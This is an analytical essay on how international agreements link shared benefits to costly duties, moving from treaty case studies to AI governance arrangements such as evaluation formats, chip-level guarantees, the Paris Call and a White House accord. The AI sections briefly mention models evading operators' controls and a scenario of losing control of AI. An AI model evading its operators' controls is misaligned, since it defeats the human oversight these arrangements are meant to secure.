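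The unilateral groups were quicker to try linkage, but their attempts often failed. When the benefit was low, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. After the first vote they earned 10.8 points a round on average, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned without linkage. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed either kept failing or gave up on linkage. The multilateral groups started slowly, and a quarter of those with the low benefit never linked. Waiting did them little harm, though, because they could try again at the next vote.

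Over the whole experiment, the multilateral rule produced clearly better results when the benefit was low. When the benefit was high, average payoffs didn't differ to a statistically significant degree, although the worst-performing groups still did better under the multilateral rule. So if recognition of AI certificates is worth only a little more than the tests cost, how countries start the pact could determine whether it works.

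The students earned only about €20 each in the high-benefit groups and €12 in the low-benefit ones, and they weren't allowed to talk. Governments can talk, which should help them coordinate, but they face elections, lobbyists and old grudges. The experiment also assumed that trade would continue if a group didn't link, so it can't show whether a failed attempt at linkage would damage trade for years.

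### Safety in numbers

The multilateral rule copies a common treaty clause under which the agreement takes effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. The treaties on the ozone layer and on oil pollution from ships included such clauses.

Suppose the pact in which recognition is worth 1 point per partner takes effect once four of the five countries have signed. If only three sign, they have no obligations and lose nothing. If four sign, the fifth joins too, because it gets 14 points by joining and 13 by staying out, counting the tests, the safety they provide and recognition. Without a pact, each country would get 9 points.

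The minimum number of signatures has to match the tipping point. If three signatures were enough, the three members would get 8 points each, less than with no pact. The two outsiders would get 12 each and wouldn't want to join, since a fourth member would get only 11. If the pact required all five signatures, one country could block it and demand concessions.

Signatures also have to be binding. Until the fifth country joins, each of the first four could go from 11 points to 12 by dropping out. The other two versions of the experiment required the same majority but let everyone play either card after the vote, and these groups did no better than the unilateral ones. The published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires a majority that both agrees and commits.

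In theory, nobody could lose by voting for linkage under the multilateral rule, yet many students voted against it. They may have assumed that the others would choose their cards much as before. If the others chose at random, with equal odds, a student would expect to earn more by staying with the unlinked game and playing black. After the experiment, students who had never played the linked game reported similar expectations of the others' behaviour in both games, while those who had played it did not. Negotiators may have to convince governments that a pact will change what other countries do before calculations of its benefits can persuade them.

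### A giant, or a second club

All of this assumes that countries are equal, which Barrett and Dannenberg say needs closer examination. Nordhaus's regions do differ. Across the 40 versions of his club with tariffs, Canada joined 88% of the time and South Africa 45%, largely because South Africa's economy depends more on carbon.

Suppose one of the five countries in the certificate example has such a large home market that recognition abroad is worth only 0.5 points per partner, so it stays out of the pact. The other four value each other's recognition at 3 points, but the large country's at 9, because its market is so attractive. If all four join, each gets 9 points from its three partners and gives up 3 for the tests, for a net gain of 6. A country that left to side with the large country would get 9 points and give up nothing, so all four would want to leave. They would stay if the large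 country's recognition were worth less than 6 points.

The members could offer the giant a lighter duty or a payment, but special terms create problems too. Nordhaus excluded payments from his model because they make agreements unstable. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and any new split can be upset in the same way.

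A rival standard weakens the pact even when no country is much larger than the others. Suppose two of the five countries run their own certificate system, require no safety tests and will never join the pact. A country choosing between them and two members of the pact gets two partners either way. It gains the same recognition from both, so it saves 3 points by choosing the rival, even if recognition is worth 100 points per partner. The pact's shared benefit can offset a net safety cost only to the extent that it exceeds what the rival offers without the safety duty.

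### Bigger fines, fewer members

Unlike the students, who could see every card, a country can't see every test that another country's developers run. Suppose a member of the pact could secretly skip the tests, save 3 points and keep its recognition unless it got caught. If recognition by four partners is worth 12 points, the threat of losing it deters cheating only when the chance of detection is above one in four. If recognition is worth 4 points, the chance must be above three in four. The largest safety cost a pact can support is therefore proportional to the chance of detection. If members catch only half the cheats, a benefit of 12 points supports a cost of at most 6.

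They also have to act on what they find. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. If the certificate pact expelled a cheat, each remaining member would lose a partner, so they might well look for an excuse not to.

They could fine the cheat instead. A larger fine deters more cheating, but it can also discourage honest countries from joining, because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose recognition is worth 4 points in total, the tests still cost 3, and inspectors catch half the cheats but also wrongly accuse one honest member in ten. An honest member expects to gain 1 point minus a tenth of the fine, so it will join only if the fine is below 10 points. Cheating saves 3 points but raises the chance of being fined from 10% to 50%,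 so the fine must be above 7.5 points to deter it. A fine between 7.5 and 10 points therefore deters cheating while still leaving honest countries a reason to join.

If inspectors caught only 30% of cheats, the fine would have to be above 15 to deter cheating, but a country would refuse to join if the fine was above 10, so no fine could achieve both. If the rate of false accusations were halved, any fine between 12 and 20 would work. More accurate inspections deter cheating and make countries more willing to join, whereas higher fines deter cheating but discourage countries from joining. When recognition is worth 12 points instead of 4, fines matter much less to a country's decision to join, and some fines can work even with poor inspectors.

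Governments also have reason to dislike large fines because they may want to break the rules themselves one day. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when an important industry demands protection. Similarly, a government might want the option of letting its leading AI developer skip a test if that developer was falling behind a foreign competitor.

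One way around this is to admit only countries that expect to keep the rules, so that they can agree on stricter duties and heavier penalties. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a quantitative study of the world trade system, found some of the first evidence consistent with a trade-off between how much an organisation requires and how many members it has. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, by contrast, the pact can support a higher cost with each new member, because each one adds a trading partner and accepts the same duty as everyone else. Real candidates may accept only a lighter duty. If a sixth country will join the certificate pact only when the net cost of the tests falls from 3 points to 1 for every member, the six will together bear 6 points of safety costs, down from 15 for the original five.

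## When have useful international rules carried costly duties?

Governments and companies have faced similar choices with real money at stake. Each case below combined a benefit many parties wanted with a duty some of them disliked. The duty spread almost everywhere in the first two cases, but not in the last two.

| Case | Shared benefit | Duty | Who could withhold the benefit? | Could others see a breach? |
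|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Use of the world's ports | Fit special tanks and washing equipment | Any state with a port | Yes |
| Ozone treaty | Trade in certain chemicals and products | Stop making and using the chemicals | Any member | Staying out, yes; secret production, not easily |
| 2012 telecommunications treaty | Connections between countries' networks | Act on network security and spam | In practice, nobody | Hardly |
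| China's wireless security rule | Sales in China | Build in a Chinese security system | The Chinese government | Yes |

### Oil at sea

In the 1950s, after delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the oil had stuck to the tanks, and the captain pumped the oily water overboard before reaching the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker lost 400 tons a voyage this way. Tankers together dumped a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

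The treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, limits what captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, they can release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, they can release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. On a voyage without cargo, a tanker can discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, so a ship that carries 100,000 tons may release less than 7 tons instead of 400.

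MARPOL also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude-oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater, which leaves much less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

The discharge limits looked easier to comply with than the equipment rules. The segregated tanks required by the equipment rules added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, and earned the owner nothing. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Oil companies backed the discharge limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and agreed to them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

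Yet *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" among tankers with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. The comparison is unusually clean, because both rules covered the same countries over the same years. Mitchell also argues that both gave the industry strong financial reasons to cheat. The $17,000 saving does not necessarily contradict this, because much of it presumably went to whoever owned the cargo. When an independent tanker owner carried an oil company's cargo, the tanker owner's crew did the extra work but the oil company kept the oil.

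A captain who dumped oil at night left a slick that could have come from any passing ship, so a patrol had to catch the tanker in the act. Even then, if the tanker exceeded the limit of 60 litres a mile outside the coastal zone, only the country where it was registered could prosecute, and that country may have had little interest in doing so. The limit on the total dumped during a voyage was easier to check, since a tanker that arrived at an oil terminal with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But the inspectors there worked for oil-exporting states, which wanted ships to load and leave quickly, and the oil might have been dumped far from those states' own beaches.

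An illegal discharge that goes unnoticed at the time will probably never be noticed, but inspectors could find a missing ballast tank in any port the tanker visited, or in the shipyard before it ever sailed. If a tanker calls at ten ports a year for 20 years, and each visit carries only a 2% chance of an inspection, the chance that nobody ever notices the missing tank is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

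The penalty was also easier to impose. A port state could detain a tanker that lacked the required equipment, which cost the owner money at once and didn't depend on a foreign court. Mitchell credits the rules with preventing breaches as well as deterring them. An owner who wanted to leave the required tanks out of a new ship needed a shipbuilder, a safety inspector and an insurer who would all accept it.

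Barrett and Dannenberg point out that coastal states had their own reason to keep out tankers without segregated tanks, and that the equipment standard had a strong network effect. A tanker that can enter only half the world's oil ports is hard to hire out, and it becomes harder as more ports refuse it. The rule still wasn't self-enforcing in the strict sense, because a tanker can sail well without segregated tanks. Port states enforced the rule, but they could do so with little effort, one ship at a time, and doing so protected their own beaches.

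### The chemicals that outsiders couldn't trade

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce them. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

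A country that stayed out could have benefited from the others' cuts without making any itself. It could also have attracted manufacturers trying to escape the rules, a problem economists call leakage. If members cut their production of ozone-depleting chemicals by 100 tons and factories elsewhere then make 40 tons more, total production falls by only 60 tons.

The Protocol therefore bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and it extended the ban to products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Barrett models the effect in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016). The ban stops leakage, but members and outsiders both lose the gains from trading with each other, so whether a country joins depends on how many others have joined, much as in the linked pacts of the card experiment.

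Suppose a country trades these goods with 30 others and earns $1 million a year from each. Giving up CFCs would cost it $8 million. If ten of the others have joined, staying out costs it $10 million in lost trade. Joining costs it $28 million, because it gives up CFCs and can no longer trade with the 20 countries still outside, so it stays out. If 25 have joined, staying out costs $25 million and joining only $13 million, so it joins. The tipping point is 19, where the two costs are equal. To take effect, the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption.

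It is hard to prove that countries joined for this reason. Many ratified within a few years of one another, but they may all have been reacting to the same scientific news or to the same fall in the price of substitutes. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tries to separate these explanations. His model treats a treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to take part, and it assumes that the net benefit of membership grows over time. He uses ratification dates to estimate whether each new member also made the others more or less eager to join. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused later ones, and that the trade ban was the reason.

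This is better evidence than a cluster of dates, but it still comes from a single list of dates for each treaty, so it depends on how well the model describes the growing benefit of joining. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, have since modelled environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, allowing countries to leave after joining and to be unsure how much they gain when others ratify. In their simulations, arrangements that make each ratification encourage the next can bring full membership sooner.

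Sceptics think the cuts in CFCs were mainly due to cheap substitutes and domestic interests. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Its Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the health benefits to Americans, mainly from fewer cancers, would far exceed the cost of the cuts even if no other country made any. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could hope to sell the replacements, and if it had to face limits at home, it preferred its foreign competitors to face them too. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid for much of the change.

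This explains why the United States wanted a treaty better than it explains why nearly every other country joined one, although the fund must have persuaded some of them. The treaty also helped bring about the substitutes, since companies invested in them partly because they expected it to create a market. *Earth stewardship* attributes the success only "in part" to the threat of trade restrictions, which seems about right. The two explanations also depend on each other. In the example, if giving up CFCs cost $40 million instead of $8 million, the tipping point would be 35 countries, and there are only 30 others. The trade ban would then achieve nothing, however strictly the members applied it.

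The ban also did little to reveal members that cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and China had been a member since 1991. Everyone could see who had ratified, but finding the factories that were breaking the rules took air samples and years of work, and was possible only because the chemical escapes into air that anyone can measure.

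### A treaty that the network didn't need

In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their telephone networks and pay each other. Most of the technical proposals were routine and drew little objection. For instance, delegates wanted travellers to get clearer information about the price of using a phone abroad.

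Russia and several allies went much further, proposing that states have the right to manage the internet within their borders, including its names and addresses. Some European network operators wanted companies that send a lot of traffic, such as video services, to pay the networks that deliver it. The United States and its allies feared that such rules would give governments an excuse to censor the internet and would replace a system run largely by engineers and companies.

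The final text left out the most ambitious proposals and stated that it didn't cover the content of communications. But it asked governments to work on network security and act against unsolicited bulk messages. Opponents thought a government can't block spam without deciding which messages people should receive. The conference also adopted a non-binding resolution giving the ITU a part in discussions about the internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed in Dubai, including Russia and China. The other 55, including the United States, Britain and most of Europe, didn't.

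Phone calls and internet traffic continued to flow between countries that joined the new treaty and those that didn't, because network operators connect through commercial contracts and shared technical standards, neither of which depended on the treaty. When it took effect in 2015, countries that hadn't joined remained under the 1988 version.

The treaty's supporters therefore had nothing to offer in return for the duties they wanted. In theory, they could have cut off countries that refused to sign, but a Russian operator that stopped exchanging traffic with America would have cut its own customers off from American websites, and the signatories showed no interest in trying. The duties were also so vague that nobody could have identified a breach, since a government that promises to make an effort against spam can always say that it has made one.

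Whether this counts as a failure depends on one's view of the proposals. Countries that refused to sign had prevented rules they considered dangerous. But they also lost the harmless parts of the text, including the clearer phone prices, because they couldn't accept those without the rest. The negotiators had added disputed duties to a technical agreement, and as a result fewer countries joined it.

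### Wi-Fi with Chinese characteristics

In 2001, researchers showed how an eavesdropper could work out the key protecting a network that used Wi-Fi's first security system. China had a reasonable motive for wanting a better system, and in 2003 its government announced a national standard called WAPI. Every Wi-Fi product sold in the country would have to support it, with full compliance required by 1 June 2004.

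WAPI used a secret encryption method, which the government shared with only about two dozen Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them to build a compliant product, which might have meant showing its designs to a competitor. It would also have had to develop a separate version for China, since equipment that used only WAPI couldn't connect securely to ordinary Wi-Fi equipment.

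China seemed to be in a stronger position than the governments in Dubai, because it could withhold access to a huge market and its inspectors could easily test whether a laptop supported WAPI. But Intel, whose chips provided Wi-Fi in many laptops, said it wouldn't meet the deadline. Banning its chips would have hurt Chinese customers as well as Intel, and Chinese factories were making laptops for buyers worldwide who wanted ordinary Wi-Fi. The American government also treated the rule as an unfair barrier to trade. In April 2004, China agreed to postpone it indefinitely.

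The engineers' association behind Wi-Fi then removed the best argument for a rival standard by approving a much stronger security system in June 2004, which users soon knew as WPA2. China also proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the national standards bodies rejected it and voted for the Wi-Fi engineers' system.

The Chinese government still had enough power over its market to get WAPI into phones. When the iPhone officially went on sale in China in 2009, it had no Wi-Fi because regulators weren't approving phones with ordinary Wi-Fi. They then began to approve phones that supported both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi, and Apple released one in 2010. Phone makers could add WAPI without giving up anything their customers cared about. But people went on connecting to ordinary Wi-Fi because their homes, offices and cafés already used it.

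### Are states better at coordinating than at enforcing?

Barrett argues in a 2016 paper that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides on climate policy, he describes the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He calls the Montreal Protocol the best climate agreement so far, because CFCs also warm the planet. By eliminating them, the Protocol cut greenhouse gases by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, tried and failed to cut.

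Ruhr University Bochum's 2021 lecture slides on the 2016 paper use a model without linkage to show why voluntary treaties disappoint. A country gives up 1 point to contribute to a public good, and each contribution gives every country *b* points. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then decide together whether to contribute. They contribute only if there are more than 1/*b* of them, which is enough to make it worthwhile.

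Suppose there are ten countries and *b* is 0.4. Two members would each contribute 1 point and get 0.8 back, so they wouldn't take part. Three members would each get 1.2 points back, and none would leave, because the treaty would then collapse. A fourth country would gain 0.6 points by joining, but it gets 1.2 by staying out and contributing nothing. So only three countries contribute, and the ten together gain 9 points out of a possible 30.

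If *b* is only 0.15, seven countries join the treaty instead of three. But full cooperation would then gain the ten countries only 5 points in total, and the treaty gains them 3.5. In this model, a voluntary treaty can have many members only when each contribution benefits each country only a little.

Smallpox eradication, the paper's other success, was different because the last country with the disease gained more by joining in than by free riding. A country that had eliminated smallpox at home still had to vaccinate people as long as travellers could bring it back. Once all the others had eliminated it, the last country could free itself from both the disease and the need to vaccinate by doing the same. A common danger can also make joining in the better choice if everyone knows the point at which disaster strikes, because each country will then do its share to stay below it. If nobody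 knows where that point is, countries are again tempted to free ride.

The tanker and ozone treaties fit Barrett's claim, but they also show that coordination and enforcement are harder to separate than the claim suggests. Ports that detain tankers and countries that turn away shipments of CFCs are enforcing rules. They were willing to do so because detaining tankers protected the ports' own coasts, and refusing CFCs protected domestic companies that had switched to substitutes. In the other two cases, enforcement would have required Chinese regulators to deprive their own customers of laptops and the signatories in Dubai to disconnect their own networks.

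So a shared benefit seems more likely to support a costly duty when somebody can withhold it without suffering much. It also helps if a breach is visible where the party collects the benefit, as a missing tank is in port. WAPI shows that visibility isn't enough, since anyone could test whether a laptop complied. The duty also has to cost little compared with the benefit. Five million dollars was a lot to spend on a tanker's extra tanks, but a tanker without them was worth far less if ports turned it away.

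Four cases can't establish any of this, because some of the differences between two clear successes and two clear failures will be accidental. WAPI was a national rule, so it is better evidence about companies than about treaties. The most awkward difference is that the United States supported both of the rules that spread and opposed both of the ones that didn't. It had pushed for even stricter tanker rules and had reasons to cut CFCs even if other countries didn't, but it refused to sign in Dubai and pressed China to drop WAPI. The first two rules may have succeeded because of how they worked or because the most powerful country wanted them.

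## Which safety duties could each AI arrangement carry?

Port officials could enforce the tanker rules because a missing ballast tank was easy to see and they lost little by detaining the ship. AI developers don't depend on any single benefit the way tankers depend on access to ports, and some of the benefits that others could withhold are worth very little to them. The table gives the most demanding safety duty that each arrangement could plausibly support through linkage. The entries are judgements, since hardly anyone has tried these combinations.

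| Arrangement | Heaviest plausible duty | Benefit withheld | Who withholds it | Would a breach show? | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation formats | Run a minimum set of tests for dangerous abilities | One report that several regulators accept | Regulators | A missing test would, but a half-hearted one might not | Test the model in a weak setup |
| Incident sharing | Report control incidents within days of discovering them | Protection from punishment, and other developers' reports | Regulators and fellow members | Only if the incident left traces outside the company | Monitor agents less closely |
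| Content provenance | Mark AI output and preserve existing marks | The trust of editors and viewers | Picture editors and platforms | Often, if the tool is well known | Use a tool that leaves no mark |
| Registers | Have an independent reviewer accept a safety case before release | Permission to sell | Governments with attractive markets | A missing entry would, but a flawed case might not | Keep the model in-house, or register where reviewers are lenient |
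| Chip supply | Let outsiders check where chips are and what they are used for | New chips | Suppliers, on government orders | Location roughly, but use only with new hardware | Use old, smuggled or rival chips |

### What each benefit could pay for

A minimum set of tests might check whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or evade its operator's controls. Regulators could refuse any common report that omitted one of these tests. In the earlier example, a common report saved a developer 30 when five authorities accepted it, so the developer would accept tests costing up to 30 to qualify. With two authorities the common report saves only 6, and with one it saves nothing. This assumes that the authorities require some kind of report anyway. A developer that fears the results can still run every test with a poor harness, so the duty would also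 have to cover how the tests are set up.

A deadline for reporting control incidents works only as well as the developer's monitoring detects them. In the Australian Medicare case, a five-day deadline counted from OpenAI's discovery of the breach would have cut the 84-day delay only to between 49 and 79 days. Counting from the incident itself would encourage closer monitoring, but it would also give a developer that found an incident after the deadline a new reason to hide it.

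Provenance can carry only duties about content. Certificate issuers could in principle refuse signing certificates to developers that skip safety tests, but a developer that lost its certificate would release unsigned pictures, which would hurt viewers more than the developer. A mark also identifies only the tool that made a picture, so it doesn't show whether the same company's chatbot would help with a cyberattack.

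Registers can support more demanding duties, such as preparing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already prepare safety cases. If access to a market is worth 50 points to a developer and the state blocks four in five unregistered sellers, a developer that doesn't register loses 40 points on average, so it will accept a review that costs up to that much. The reviewer has to be competent and hard to fool, and a state that needs the product may still waive the requirement. The review also doesn't cover models that the developer uses only internally.

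Chip suppliers have the most valuable thing to withhold. They can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies, but a chip in the right country may still be used to train a forbidden model. There are two proposals for getting around these limits. One would enlarge the penalty for a whole country, and the other would change the chips.

### Certifying countries

*International AI Institutions*, a review of the academic literature, counted 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. One of the most detailed, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and co-authors, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies.

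The organisation would set minimum standards for how a country oversees its AI developers and check whether each country meets them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation might require both bans as a condition of certification. Each new member would then increase the trade lost by countries that stayed out, as happened with the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol.

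Trager and co-authors borrow from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In aviation, for example, an international organisation audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights if their regulator falls short of international standards. The inspectors check whether each regulator does its job, so they don't have to examine every aircraft.

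Certifying countries also gives other industries a reason to care about AI safety. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by skipping its tests, while other exporters in the same country would lose $5 billion if the country lost its certificate. Those exporters would probably raise this risk with the government. A government that gave equal weight to every dollar would tolerate the skipped tests only if it thought the chance of losing the certificate was below 2%.

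The size of the penalty is also a weakness, because other countries would hesitate to cut off a whole economy over one developer's lapse. They would hesitate most over the United States, whose AI products their own companies depend on. If they certified it regardless of how well it supervised its developers, the certificate would mean little, but if they refused, they might isolate themselves.

Customs officers can turn away a refrigerator containing CFCs, but they couldn't tell by inspecting a shirt whether it was designed with uncertified AI. The ban would therefore be easier to apply to AI services and products that contain AI than to everything that AI helped to make. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model.

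### Checks inside the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to learn what an AI chip is doing. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the chip inside a protective case, and the device would disable itself if somebody tampered with it. The processor could produce statements about the chip's work that others can verify, and could also block certain kinds of work.

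Rival states would have to trust the same device. They could design it together and make one another justify every choice, so that nobody could slip in a hidden weakness. Or two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think this would be affordable even if it doubled the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one bad device if 1,000 were compromised, but less than a 10% chance if 100 were. Sampling therefore works better against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, which takes many chips, than against a thief who wants to copy a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

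The devices could support two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, states would use them to prove that they were following common rules, and would retaliate if another state broke the rules or stopped providing proof. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a compute limit unless it had passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no state could suddenly exempt its own chips.

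Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs to see whether states would stay in such agreements. If both blocs cooperate, they keep the present balance of power and avoid the major risks. If one defects, the race restarts with that bloc ahead, and both face a risk of catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over AI. In the model, both would stay if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance, the first to defect wins at most 75% of the time, and each sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if the race restarts.

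Simple payoffs give a similar result. Let the present balance be worth 100 points to each bloc, winning 150, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. Without a catastrophe, a bloc that defects first can expect 112.5 points (three quarters of 150). If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, defecting is worth

112.5(1 − *r*) − 100*r*,

which is less than 100 when *r* is above about 6%. But if winning is worth 200 points, *r* has to be above 20%, and if it is worth 300, above about 38%. The agreement therefore depends on what each government believes about both the danger and the prize. One that expects to dominate the world by winning, and thinks the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated, will leave.

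Quick detection makes defection less attractive. If the other bloc notices at once and starts racing too, the first to defect might win only 60% of the time. Defecting would then be worth 90 points even without any risk of catastrophe, so the bloc would do better to stay. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than a fixed ruleset. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. A ruleset would be safer only if a few hours of cheating could win the race or cause a disaster, which they don't currently find plausible.

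Both versions depend on retaliation or locks, since a state that broke the rules unnoticed would suffer no immediate loss apart from the added danger. Powerful chips made before the agreement would have no guarantee processor, so states would need to register them and watch for secret stockpiles. A government could also claim to have lost some chips and then use them in secret. To counter this, chips could require a regularly renewed licence, which the authorities could refuse to renew for missing chips, or be designed to stop working unless they can confirm that they are close to an approved computer.

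A chip also can't always detect whether its work is dangerous, because a company might use a calculation to repair its software and a criminal might use the same calculation to break into it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a compromise in which the chips block some kinds of training outright, while states share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

Somebody would have to make the new devices a condition of supply. No country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a group of supplier countries could impose this condition more easily than any one of them alone. In November 2026 the United States, Japan, South Korea and seven other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*, a senior American official expected the Netherlands, the home of ASML, to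 sign soon afterwards. These countries could demand guarantee processors, but their declaration covers the security of supply, not how anyone trains a model.

### What did the signatories promise in Paris?

Governments and companies made much lighter promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of talks hosted by President Macron of France on 9 November 2026. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and build a public collection of tests and findings.

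Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on control incidents is weaker, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

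The lists of signatories don't match. The Dutch government names nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and notes that the list is still changing. The texts also differ by a word, "verification", which the Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include among the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian copy omits.

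Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. BetaKit questions how much the call can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

A signatory could break most of these promises with little consequence. A developer that couldn't shut down its models would be in trouble if its agents got out of control, so it has good reason to build a shutdown mechanism. But the call doesn't specify when the developer must use it, and shutting down a profitable model costs more than building the mechanism. A developer that concealed a known risk would lose something only if someone found out. One that turned away an outside evaluator could claim that the evaluation wasn't appropriate. A signatory that didn't report a control incident would barely have violated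 the call, though it might have broken a law.

Stanciuc notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. He seems right, except that he may be a little too pessimistic about the standard format for test results, which could save the signatories work.

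### The White House accord

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently, and a committee of independent board members should see that the company fixes any problems.

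The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies writes that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from the accord's phrase "we believe each company should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

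The companies also say that they "are committed" to the controls, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But each company can decide what this involves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or required testing method, so a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still meet its commitment.

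A company that neglected the first layer would risk lawsuits and embarrassment if its agents broke into somebody's computers, so it has some reason to keep that part anyway. Skipping the outside audit would save it money and help it avoid awkward findings. Its main worry might be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably wouldn't act against one that hired a weak auditor.

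The accord could still lead to binding rules. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would put the deadline around the beginning of February 2027.

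Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google and Meta agreed in Washington to outside audits but did not sign the Paris call, which also includes promises about shutting models down and publishing test results. They may have objected to those promises or followed their government's lead.

### Should governments wait for a crisis?

People who want stronger rules disagree about what has to come first. In June 2026, at a meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led body to set AI standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should take part as well as companies, and someone should enforce the standards. Without enforcement, companies would get the uniform rules they want while only appearing accountable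 to the public.

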